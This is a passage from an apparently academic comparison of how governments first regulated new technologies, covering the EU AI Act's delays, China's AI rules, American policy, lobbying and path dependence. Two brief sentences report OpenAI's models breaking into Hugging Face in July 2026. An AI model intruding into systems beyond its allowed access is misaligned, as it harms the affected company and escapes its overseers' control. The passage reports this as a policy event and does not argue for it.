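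The template the EU inherited therefore contributed to the delay. Toy makers had decades of experience to put into standards, but nobody had comparable experience in measuring whether hiring software is fair. Companies faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

Missing standards were only part of the reason for the change. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, traces it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness and to a call by EU leaders that November for a "simplification revolution". The AI changes came in one of ten packages loosening rules on subjects from chemicals to cars, and missing AI standards cannot explain the other nine. Lobbying is most visible in the treatment of machinery. Late standards would have justified allowing more time, but legislators also moved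 AI in machines out of the AI Act's direct reach and into the law on machinery, as German machine makers had wanted.

Parliament approved the changes on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, reported that disagreement over the list of regulated products had delayed the deal that spring. The new law entered into force in late July, days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

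| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most rules on disclosing AI content |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI tools for sexual images of people without their consent and for child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
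| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also softened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understood AI, and now requires them to take measures to support such training. But it increased control through new bans, which the Commission had not proposed. Legislators added them after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real women and children during the winter. This is a clear case of control following visible harm, in a law meant to reduce burdens.

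Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real", since the demanding rules will still arrive. Csernatoni (2025), writing before the changes were proposed, had the opposite concern, that Europe's turn to deregulation would weaken democratic oversight. Raposo understates the delay's effect. A company that sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The delay gave a company with a hiring tool 16 more months to qualify for that exemption.

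Meanwhile the rules on powerful models became stricter in practice. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July, and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

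The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, whether they had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed. In an open letter, three campaign groups, several researchers and two members of Parliament asked the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and withdrawals if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

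### Was Europe building a market?

A rival interpretation is that the Commission mainly wanted the AI Act to set one set of rules for a market of 450 million people before 27 governments wrote their own, rather than to control a dangerous technology. On this view, the Commission also hoped that foreign companies would adopt European rules everywhere, a result the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The concern about Germany, Denmark and Malta in the white paper supports this interpretation. So does the law's main legal basis, an article of the EU treaty that allows legislation to make the single market work.

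The legal basis is weaker evidence of a market motive than it seems, because the EU has no general power to legislate on safety and its lawmakers use the same article to regulate cigarettes and toys. A ban on social scoring also does not help build a market. Still, a market motive explains the delay better than Europeans being more frightened of AI than Americans. Officials who wanted a single market had good reason to postpone rules that companies could not yet follow and most governments were not ready to enforce. They also had reason not to repeal the rules, since that would have let national governments write their own.

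### China's first rules

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan also called for AI laws and regulations, so officials intended to promote and control AI at the same time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, took charge of most of the rules.

China first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees. State newspapers had criticized news apps since 2017 for choosing stories based on readers' clicks, which took decisions about the news away from editors the Communist Party could supervise. Rules that took effect on March 1, 2022, required companies to promote "mainstream values" and let users switch recommendations off. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilize people had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration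 of China (CAC).

The same rules required delivery platforms to protect their workers. In September 2020, a Chinese magazine had reported that delivery apps kept shortening riders' deadlines until many rode dangerously to meet them, and the article caused an outcry. Harm to riders therefore explains this one requirement, but the concern about news was older and applied to more of the industry.

The CAC signed the next rules, on synthetic media, on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. They required companies to verify users' identities, label convincing fakes and get consent before altering a person's face or voice. The CAC called the technology "deep synthesis", a term that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced to Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, which had promoted it as a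 neutral alternative to "deepfake".

### How the generative AI rules became milder

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. Alibaba presented its chatbot the same day. The final rules followed in July and took effect on August 15.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and users of generative AI that serves the public | Services to the public in mainland China, with an exemption for research and internal use |
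| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | The same |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take steps to improve these qualities |
| Security review | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
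| Users' identity | Providers must collect real names | No such clause |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must stop it, retrain the model and report it, with no deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None beyond existing laws |

The CAC dropped or weakened demands that no developer could meet, since nobody knows how to make a language model's output always accurate. It kept the political requirement and the review of services that can influence public opinion. The exemption for internal use mattered most to industry, because a bank or factory could now use a model without asking the CAC.

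The timing suggests why the final rules were looser than the draft. On April 28, after the draft came out, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence and for an environment that encouraged innovation. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final rules, including the planning commission and the science ministry, which promote industry. American limits on chip exports, in force since October 2022, had made it more urgent to help Chinese developers. Companies and law professors had also criticized the draft, but their comments matched the leadership's wishes, so it is hard to tell how much influence they had on their own.

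### Information control alongside promotion

Chinese officials framed AI as a problem of information control, in which the main danger of a technology is what it might lead people to read, believe or do together. The American security framing of 2026 focused instead on what foreigners might do with a hacking tool. Chinese officials took their frame from existing internet rules, which already made companies responsible for content and required reviews of services that could mobilize people.

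In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for this difference in the wording of official texts from 2023 to 2025 by mapping which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability". In the European texts, safety was most strongly associated with "health". The most influential terms in the Chinese network concerned generated content and its labeling, while those in the European network were "conformity assessment" and "notified body". The method measures how officials write, and the results depend on which documents are included, since a collection that contains labeling rules will naturally have many labeling terms. Still, the pattern agrees with the rules themselves.

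This approach leaves industry a lot of room. A model that inspects welds or reads X-rays does not spread political opinions, so the CAC has little interest in it. Since 2025 the State Council has promoted such uses through a program called "AI Plus". The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) that Premier Li Qiang's cabinet met on October 16, 2026, and called for more AI in the real economy, more computing capacity and data, and safety measures that vary by industry. An action plan issued in July, which also covered international cooperation, included data, computing power and shared open-source systems alongside governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

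China kept adding controls on content. Since September 1, 2025, Chinese services have had to put a visible label on AI-made text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to be AI-made. The EU's comparable rules started eleven months later. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for companion chatbots, which would require a human to take over if a user talked of suicide.

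The government was less eager to pass one general law. The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft AI law to the legislature. Its 2025 plan, published a few months after the developer DeepSeek had shown how strong Chinese models were, dropped the draft and mentioned only continued work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". Officials gave no detailed reason, but they may have feared slowing a successful industry or preferred narrow rules that agencies could revise quickly. Legislators did add a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for better risk monitoring. By July 2026 the government was proposing to speed up AI legislation, according to *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (Li, 2026).

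### How strictly China enforces its rules

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that the Chinese rules are much milder than they look. She says they offer the public little protection, and that Beijing uses them mainly to tell companies, investors and local officials that it wants the industry to grow. The state funds AI companies and buys from them, so it has reasons not to punish them. If Zhang is right, China had never intended to apply strict controls, so it did not loosen its stance in 2023.

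A copyright case supports her view. In February 2024 a Guangzhou court found an AI service liable for producing images of the Japanese character Ultraman, but ordered it to pay only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), which is too little to change how anyone trains a model.

Her account explains the treatment of political content less well. Under official guidance from early 2024, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and reach a 90 percent pass rate before they apply for approval. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 pieces of content. DeepSeek's app refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT are not available to the Chinese public, which also protects domestic developers from their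 strongest rivals. Chinese officials enforce the rules that protect the party's control of information more strictly than those that protect artists and consumers.

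## What set the first stance in each case

In most of these cases, officials took their first stance before the technology had visibly hurt anyone. The table compares the circumstances of each first stance. Genetic engineering in the United States has two rows because officials treated research and crops differently.

| Case | Salient harm before the first rules | Position of incumbents | Security framing | Inherited legal category | First stance |
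|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet commerce, US, 1997 | A pornography scare, but no known injuries | Telephone companies sought fees or curbs, online firms wanted freedom | None | "Enhanced service", which the FCC left alone | Permissive |
| Encryption, US, after 1945 | None | Few private sellers at first; computer firms later opposed controls | Threat | Munition | Controlling for exports, permissive at home |
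| Nuclear power, US, 1946 | None from reactors | No industry yet | Threat | None | Government monopoly |
| Genetic research, US, 1976 | None | Researchers asked for limits | Almost none | None, so the NIH used grant conditions | Controlling for grant holders |
| Modified crops, US, 1986 | None | Companies wanted some federal review to reassure customers | None | Laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests | Mostly permissive |
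| Modified crops, Europe, 1990 | None | Companies organized late | None | Food and pesticide laws, which officials thought inadequate | Controlling |
| AI, EU, 2021 | No famous accident | Heaviest lobbying came later, in 2023 | Little | Product-safety law | Controlling for high-risk uses |
| AI, China, 2022 | Danger to delivery riders, behind one rule | Little visible opposition | Threat to social stability | Rules on internet content | Controlling for services to the public |
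| AI, US, 2023 | None from the most capable models | Leading developers accepted some rules | Both threat and asset | Defense Production Act, used for reporting | Permissive, with a reporting duty |

A factor is necessary for control if governments never impose control without it, and sufficient if they always impose control when it is present. Nine decisions can show that a factor is not necessary or not sufficient, but they cannot prove that it is necessary or sufficient everywhere.

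Three comparisons are especially useful because the cases in each had much in common. The Clinton administration made policy on online trade and encryption in the same years and heard from many of the same companies. American and European officials wrote rules for the same kinds of crops within four years of each other. The United States had the same president and the same declared AI policy before and after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

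### Visible harm

The crop comparison is the clearest evidence that harm does not explain the first stance, because Europe and the United States chose different stances when modified organisms had injured nobody in either place. American officials also controlled encryption, reactors and genetic research without waiting for an accident, so harm is not necessary for control.

Harm is not enough to produce a controlling stance either. When OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, the main federal response was a voluntary accord. The pornography scare of 1995 led to a criminal law but left the rest of internet policy alone. Harm did lead to stricter rules on particular problems, such as China's protections for delivery riders and the EU's ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without consent, but these rules did not change the general stance.

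Timing partly explains this result. Governments usually take a first stance while few people use the technology, so there has been little chance for anyone to get hurt. The American drug law of 1938 followed more than 100 deaths, but companies had been selling medicines for generations by then. Harm may be more likely to overturn an old stance than to set a first one.

To find the events behind early American AI policy, the political scientist Daniel Schiff coded 63 strategy documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 (*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, 2023). The great majority of the events and statistics that officials cited concerned economic gains or foreign rivals, and very few concerned social harm. Officials often endorsed ethical AI in general terms without proposing anything specific. When they did make proposals, such as on privacy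 or trust, they often argued that trustworthy products would attract more customers. The documents contain only the reasons officials were willing to publish, so they may understate private worries about harm.

### Public concern

Public concern might push governments to control a technology before it hurts anyone. Schiff tested part of this idea in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify messages that framed AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. He then estimated how much Congress's weekly output rose when the public's output rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing from its average.

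| Subject of the messages | Extra messages from Congress per week | Increase over the weekly average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed. Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress to pay attention to AI, but has no special influence when discussing ethics.

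His first conclusion is the stronger one. Congress had much less effect on the public (about 2 percent), and a second method, which let the public, Congress and the newspaper all influence each other, gave similar results. The finding on ethics is less certain because Congress sent only about two messages a week on each topic, ethics and innovation, so the difference between 13 and 20 percent could easily be chance. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more enthusiastic about AI than most voters. Still, the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress probably got their interest in ethics from somewhere else.

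Advocates are one possible source of a government's first stance. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the organization. The emails also stressed either ethics or technological competition. Compared with the control group, expert information increased engagement, measured by link clicks and by webinar sign-ups and attendance, by 28 percent, and stories increased it by 34 percent. The ethical and economic versions worked equally well, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true in both parties. But the emails did not ask legislators to take a position,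 and clicking on a link is not the same as taking one.

Attention also leads to few laws. According to *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), members of Congress have introduced 82,967 bills since 2015. Of these, 558 had titles about AI, and 14 of those 558 became law. The count leaves out AI provisions inside larger bills.

People who agree on the problems may disagree on the remedies. In the year before and the year after Germany adopted its AI strategy in 2018, newspapers, members of parliament and groups answering a government consultation discussed much the same issues, especially technology, commerce and education. Regulation was prominent in the newspapers and the consultation, while members of parliament talked more about investment and education. Public concern can put a technology on the agenda without determining whether officials will control or subsidize it.

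### Lobbying

Lobbying is not necessary for either stance. Congress created the nuclear monopoly before there was a nuclear industry, and the FCC exempted computer services from telephone regulation long before there were internet companies to ask for it. Lobbying is also not sufficient. Computer companies got the policy they wanted on online trade, which the White House supported, but lost for most of the 1990s on encryption exports, where the White House opposed them.

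*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. The study took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, because studies of famous fights tend to exaggerate the role of money, and interviewed 315 people about them. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

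Frank Baumgartner also counted how often the side with more of a given resource won, in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008).

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level allies in government | 78% | 23 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 63% | 35 |
| Business finances | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |

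The side that spent more on lobbying won barely more than half the time, whereas having allies in the White House or among congressional leaders helped a great deal. In Baumgartner's statistical model, defenders of an existing policy had an 88 percent chance of success if the administration was not trying to change it and a 29 percent chance if the administration was trying to. Money still made some difference. Defenders' chance of success was 76 percent at the 20th percentile of resources relative to their opponents and 94 percent at the 80th.

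Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, suggested three reasons why money seems to matter so little. Rich and poor groups often join the same side, so they win or lose together. Opponents raise their own spending when they see a serious challenge. Congress also has little time. In 1999 and 2000, nearly 100 groups tried to abolish a 3 percent tax on telephone bills, which Congress had created in 1898 as a luxury tax on a new invention. They had money, popular support and no organized opposition. The House voted for repeal with only two members against, but the Senate never got around to it.

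Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the findings on the 98 issues with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy outcomes with the preferences of different groups. They found that rich people and business groups had substantial influence and that average citizens had almost none. Both studies could be right because, as Baumgartner points out, lobbyists usually try to change a policy that already reflects who was powerful when officials made it. The wealthy may therefore do well overall, even though they win only about half of the new fights.

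Lobbying could matter more for a new technology with no earlier policy than it did in the 98 issues. But having no rules is also a status quo, and 68 of the 98 issues saw no change within two years. A company selling an unregulated product only needs to prevent action, which is usually easier than winning a new law. That advantage helps explain why Congress has passed so few AI laws, though it doesn't show that companies paid for this result.

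The European evidence also suggests that business does not usually win. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, argue that business is less successful than citizen groups in EU lawmaking overall, though it can protect itself when other groups are not fighting it or when the European Parliament has a limited role. On the AI Act, Parliament had an equal say with national governments. France, Germany and Italy took up their companies' case and proposed self-regulation for foundation models, but Parliament resisted, and the companies ended up with binding duties.

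AI companies have spent heavily since then. Lobbying on AI in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the two largest political funds focused on AI had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress by the end of June 2026. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) notes that AI developers still spend much less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

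Events in 2026 show that this spending is not always a reliable way to influence policy. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June, partly on export controls, and again spent more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline, though some of the spending may have been a response to that order. In March, lobbyists told Bloomberg Government that they were turning from the White House to Congress (*K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going*, 2026). Two months later, David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump by phone to cancel a signing ceremony.

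Industry may influence policy in ways that spending totals don't measure. Of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 15 named agenda-setting as a way industry does this, and 13 named advocacy. The experts worried most that companies would get weak rules or none. The interviews are good evidence about which methods to look for, but the experts could have been repeating what they had read about one another's concerns.

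*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 examples of methods that companies use to capture regulation, drawn from 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. Birhane and colleagues treat capture as an emergency, but say they did not try to measure its extent or causes. News stories cannot show either, because journalists seldom report on companies that lobby and get nothing.

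In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments cited less evidence than comments of the same length from other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited much more research and law. This is good evidence against the theory that companies capture officials by flooding them with technical material. But companies can also supply information in private meetings, and officials may listen to a company that cites nothing. Tran and colleagues note earlier research in which business had disproportionate influence on final rules.

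In these cases, lobbying mostly changed the details of a government's stance. Companies obtained a cap on nuclear liability in 1957, protection from copyright damages in 1998, and a shorter review period for AI models in 2026. The strongest evidence that lobbying can do more is California's AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed after most of the state's largest AI companies campaigned against it.

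### Security framing

Of the four factors, security framing has the strongest association with control. The Clinton administration took a permissive stance toward online trade but controlled encryption, mainly because officials described encryption as a threat and security agencies had the power to act on that description. Security framing is not necessary for control, however. Europe controlled genetically modified crops and high-risk AI without it, and the NIH controlled genetic research without any pressure from security officials.

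A perceived threat does not always lead to controls. The FBI wanted access to encrypted calls in the 1990s, but the government never required Americans to use the Clipper chip. Senator Judd Gregg's call for new controls on encryption failed even after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President Biden's 2023 order described grave dangers from AI but required only reports. Controls followed a perceived threat most reliably when an official already had a legal power that could be stretched to cover the technology.

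The events of 2026 support this qualification. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people more readily accept that commercial AI is a security matter as its abilities approach military usefulness, and Mythos brought it closer to that point. Trump's policy of winning the race with China had not changed, but officials now treated the same products as a danger too. They had no law for testing models before release, so they made testing voluntary, but they could use export law to order Anthropic to get a license. The fear was similar in both cases, and the available law did much to determine whether the response was compulsory.

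Security arguments can also be used against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that treating leadership in AI as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." It quotes companies' submissions to the White House, including Amazon's claim that national security is "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The warning fairly described American policy in 2025, but within a year the government had taken a leading American model off the market on national security grounds, so the argument was easier to resist than the paper suggested.

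Guo and Zhang argue that each government's existing habits shape how it turns security fears into rules. In the American texts they analyzed alongside the European and Chinese ones, the words most closely tied to safety were the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". They had predicted this because they expected Americans to treat AI risk as something for companies to measure and manage. But their texts end in 2025, and the export directive of June 2026 did not fit the American habit they describe. National habits explain the first stance better than they explain this sudden exception.

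### Inherited law

In six of the nine cases, officials based their first stance on an existing legal category, which makes earlier law the best guide to the form of the first rules. The EU required conformity checks for AI systems because it already required them for toys and medical devices, and China required reviews of algorithms because it already supervised online content.

Governments can take a first stance without inherited law, as Congress did in 1946, when it had no earlier nuclear statute. Inherited law also doesn't determine the stance, because European officials rejected their existing laws as a basis for regulating modified crops, while the United States relied on similar ones.

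It can also be hard to say in advance which existing law is nearest, and politicians have some choice in the matter. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) study four AI laws that American states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They describe "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever existing policy area gives them the best chance of success. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial met resistance when its supporters described the problem as racial bias. They changed the bill to require transparency, and it passed unanimously. Colorado's legislators split along party lines in 2021 over discrimination by insurers' algorithms, but some of the same opponents supported limits on facial recognition the next year.

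The study covers only successful bills, so it cannot show how often attempts to choose a favorable category fail. But it weakens the most mechanical version of the inherited-law explanation by showing that officials sometimes choose a category because they already like the stance that comes with it.

### Party, rivalry and culture

Jacobson and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the role of party. In late 2021 and early 2022 they invited 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey, and 129 did. About 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. The exact figures are uncertain because only about 2 percent responded and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

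*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a separate survey, also found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats, but overall support rose between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared.

Party therefore helps to explain how strict Americans want the rules to be, but it is a poor guide to the first stances. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, left online trade alone but defended encryption controls. The NIH restricted genetic research under one Republican, Gerald Ford, while another, Ronald Reagan, adopted the permissive policy on crops. Party matters more when a new president inherits a rival's recent policy, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

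Economic rivalry has a similar weakness as an explanation, because officials can use it to justify opposite policies. It helped open nuclear power to private firms in 1954 and probably helped soften China's rules on generative AI in 2023. But the European Commission used it first to justify its AI rules and then to delay them. Trump described AI as a race with China both before and after April 2026, so rivalry cannot explain why his administration became stricter.

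How people describe the rivalry may matter more than the rivalry itself. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Politicians have been less careful, and in Schiff's data the share of Congress's AI messages that used the competition frame rose from almost none in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019. The public had no measurable influence on this rise, so the idea probably came from officials and experts.

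Political culture explains some of the differences between countries. Sheila Jasanoff's account of how nations judge expert knowledge helps explain why Germans wanted a statute on genetic engineering while Americans wanted to examine each product. Culture has more trouble explaining why one government takes opposite stances at the same time. The Clinton administration was permissive on online trade and controlling on encryption, though the officials who made both policies shared a political culture.

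### Who writes the rules

The last rival explanation is that the stance depends on which part of the government has the expertise. It fits well in the two comparisons that the other rival explanations fit poorly. The NSA advised on encryption exports, while Ira Magaziner's team at the White House led the policy on online trade. Environment officials drafted Europe's rules on releasing modified crops, and a White House that wanted to promote the industry produced the American ones. Specialists with different training notice different dangers, and an agency responsible for a danger will be blamed for ignoring it.

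But experts without authority have achieved little, and control of the drafting explains more than knowledge of the subject. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Detroit reactor in 1956 despite its own experts' doubts, and the National Research Council's advice on 56-bit encryption took two years to become policy. Government scientists were already testing AI models in June 2026, but the commerce secretary signed the order that took Fable 5 offline.

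The choice of drafter may only carry out a decision already made, since a president who has settled on a permissive policy will give the job to an official who favors one. This is a real possibility for the American crop policy, because the Reagan administration wanted the industry to grow from the start. It is less likely in Europe, where the environment department had to prevail over other departments that preferred something closer to the American approach.

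## How long the first stances lasted

President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, while Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, is almost 31 years old. Both date from the early years of a technology, so timing alone does not explain the difference in how long they lasted. Comparing them with the other cases requires measuring duration the same way in each.

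### A rule for counting

A first stance begins on the day a rule takes legal force or, for a policy without legal force, on the day a government publishes it. It ends on the day a binding change alters the answer to one of the three questions that define a stance, which concern permission, proof and payment for harm. The change must affect all or most of the products concerned. Drafts and speeches do not count as the start or end of a stance.

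Under Section 230, which Clinton signed on February 8, 1996, the person who writes a post is liable for it and the website usually is not. In October 1998 Congress added a duty to tell customers about parental controls, which left that rule unchanged. On April 11, 2018, 22 years and two months after Section 230 was signed, Trump signed the sex-trafficking law FOSTA, which exposed websites to some suits by victims. But FOSTA changed the rule only for a narrow group of claims, and a website that hosts a libel is still protected. The first stance is therefore still in place, and has lasted 30.8 years as of December 5, 2026.

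Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the largest models to give the government their test results, which put part of the burden of proof on them. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the requirement. The order had lasted 448 days, or 14.7 months. The older American position that nobody needs permission to release a model continued throughout.

A plus sign in the table marks a stance that is still in place. The last two columns apply a looser test, under which any binding change that affects only some products also counts as ending the stance.

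| First stance | Start | End | Years | Years if amendments count | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online liability, US | February 1996 | None | 30.8+ | 22.2 | FOSTA, 2018 |
| Online commerce, US | July 1997 | None | 29.4+ | 1.3 | Children's privacy law, 1998 |
| Encryption exports, US | About 1950 | January 2000, most licenses dropped | About 50 | About 40 | Quick approval of 40-bit products, 1992 |
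| Nuclear power, US | August 1946 | August 1954, private reactors allowed | 8.1 | 8.1 | Same change |
| Genetic research, US | June 1976 | July 1981, most work exempt | 5.0 | 2.5 | First exemptions, 1979 |
| Modified crops, US | June 1986 | None | 40.4+ | About 15 | No more animal-only approvals, 2001 |
| Modified crops, Europe | April 1990 | None | 36.6+ | 10.9 | Stricter directive, 2001 |
| AI, US | October 2023 | January 2025, order revoked | 1.2 | 1.2 | Same change |
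| AI, EU | August 2024 | None | 2.3+ | 2.0 | Delays and new bans, 2026 |
| AI, China | March 2022 | None | 4.8+ | 0.9 | Synthetic media rules, 2023 |

By the main count, four of the ten stances have ended. By a looser count that treats amendments as reversals, all ten have ended, half of them within two and a half years. The looser count shortens the first stance on online commerce from more than 29 years to 16 months because of a law about children's data. The main count is better for judging whether a government changed its mind, and the looser count is better for judging how soon a firm should expect new duties.

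The figure for encryption also depends on the starting date. Around 1950 there were few private sellers for the export rules to affect. Counting from 1976 instead, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, gives about 23 years.

### Why rules get harder to remove

Path dependence can mean simply that earlier events influence later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower meaning, in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because leaving the path becomes harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

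Pierson illustrates it with an urn holding one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two-thirds or one-third. When the urn holds 50 balls of each color, a draw moves the share by only half a percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody could have predicted at the start where.

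Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and Section 230 has plausible examples of each. People pay set-up costs that are worthwhile only if an arrangement lasts, as companies did when they built websites that anyone could post on. They learn to work within the arrangement, as lawyers did once the *Zeran* ruling had interpreted the law. Others coordinate with them, as advertisers and app developers did with the large platforms. Finally, they expect the arrangement to last and plan accordingly, which helps it last.

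Pierson thinks these effects are stronger in politics than in markets. A company with a bad product can lose customers to competitors, but a legislature that keeps a bad law has no rival legislature to replace it. Voters also struggle to tell which law caused which result, and politicians give less weight to consequences that come after the next election. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a Social Security shortfall due in 2010. Legislators also often make laws hard to undo because their opponents may soon be in power.

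He concedes that a government can sometimes force everyone onto a new path at once, as Britain did with the metric system, when switching is easy. Companies could switch easily when Biden's order was revoked, because they had built little around it and only had to stop filing reports.

Laws also create groups that want to keep them. In *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Ragusa draws on a study with Nate Birkhead of 60 years of bills introduced in Congress. Repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Ragusa gives three reasons. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms to win votes, while a repeal offers only a choice between the current law and what came before it. The people who benefit from a law organize to keep it. And the party that passed the law defends it as part of its reputation.

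Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws are most likely to be repealed within ten years of passage, and that the chance then falls sharply. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that federal programs have a 4 to 5 percent risk of ending or changing form in each of their first ten years. At those rates, between 33 and 40 percent would do so within the decade.

Increasing returns predict that the risk of repeal falls as a law ages. But the risk would also fall if weak laws were repealed early and only strong ones remained, even if no law grew stronger with age. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Old laws can still be repealed. Ragusa's examples of successful repeals in the 1990s include the Glass-Steagall banking law, which was 66 years old, and the national speed limit, which was 21.

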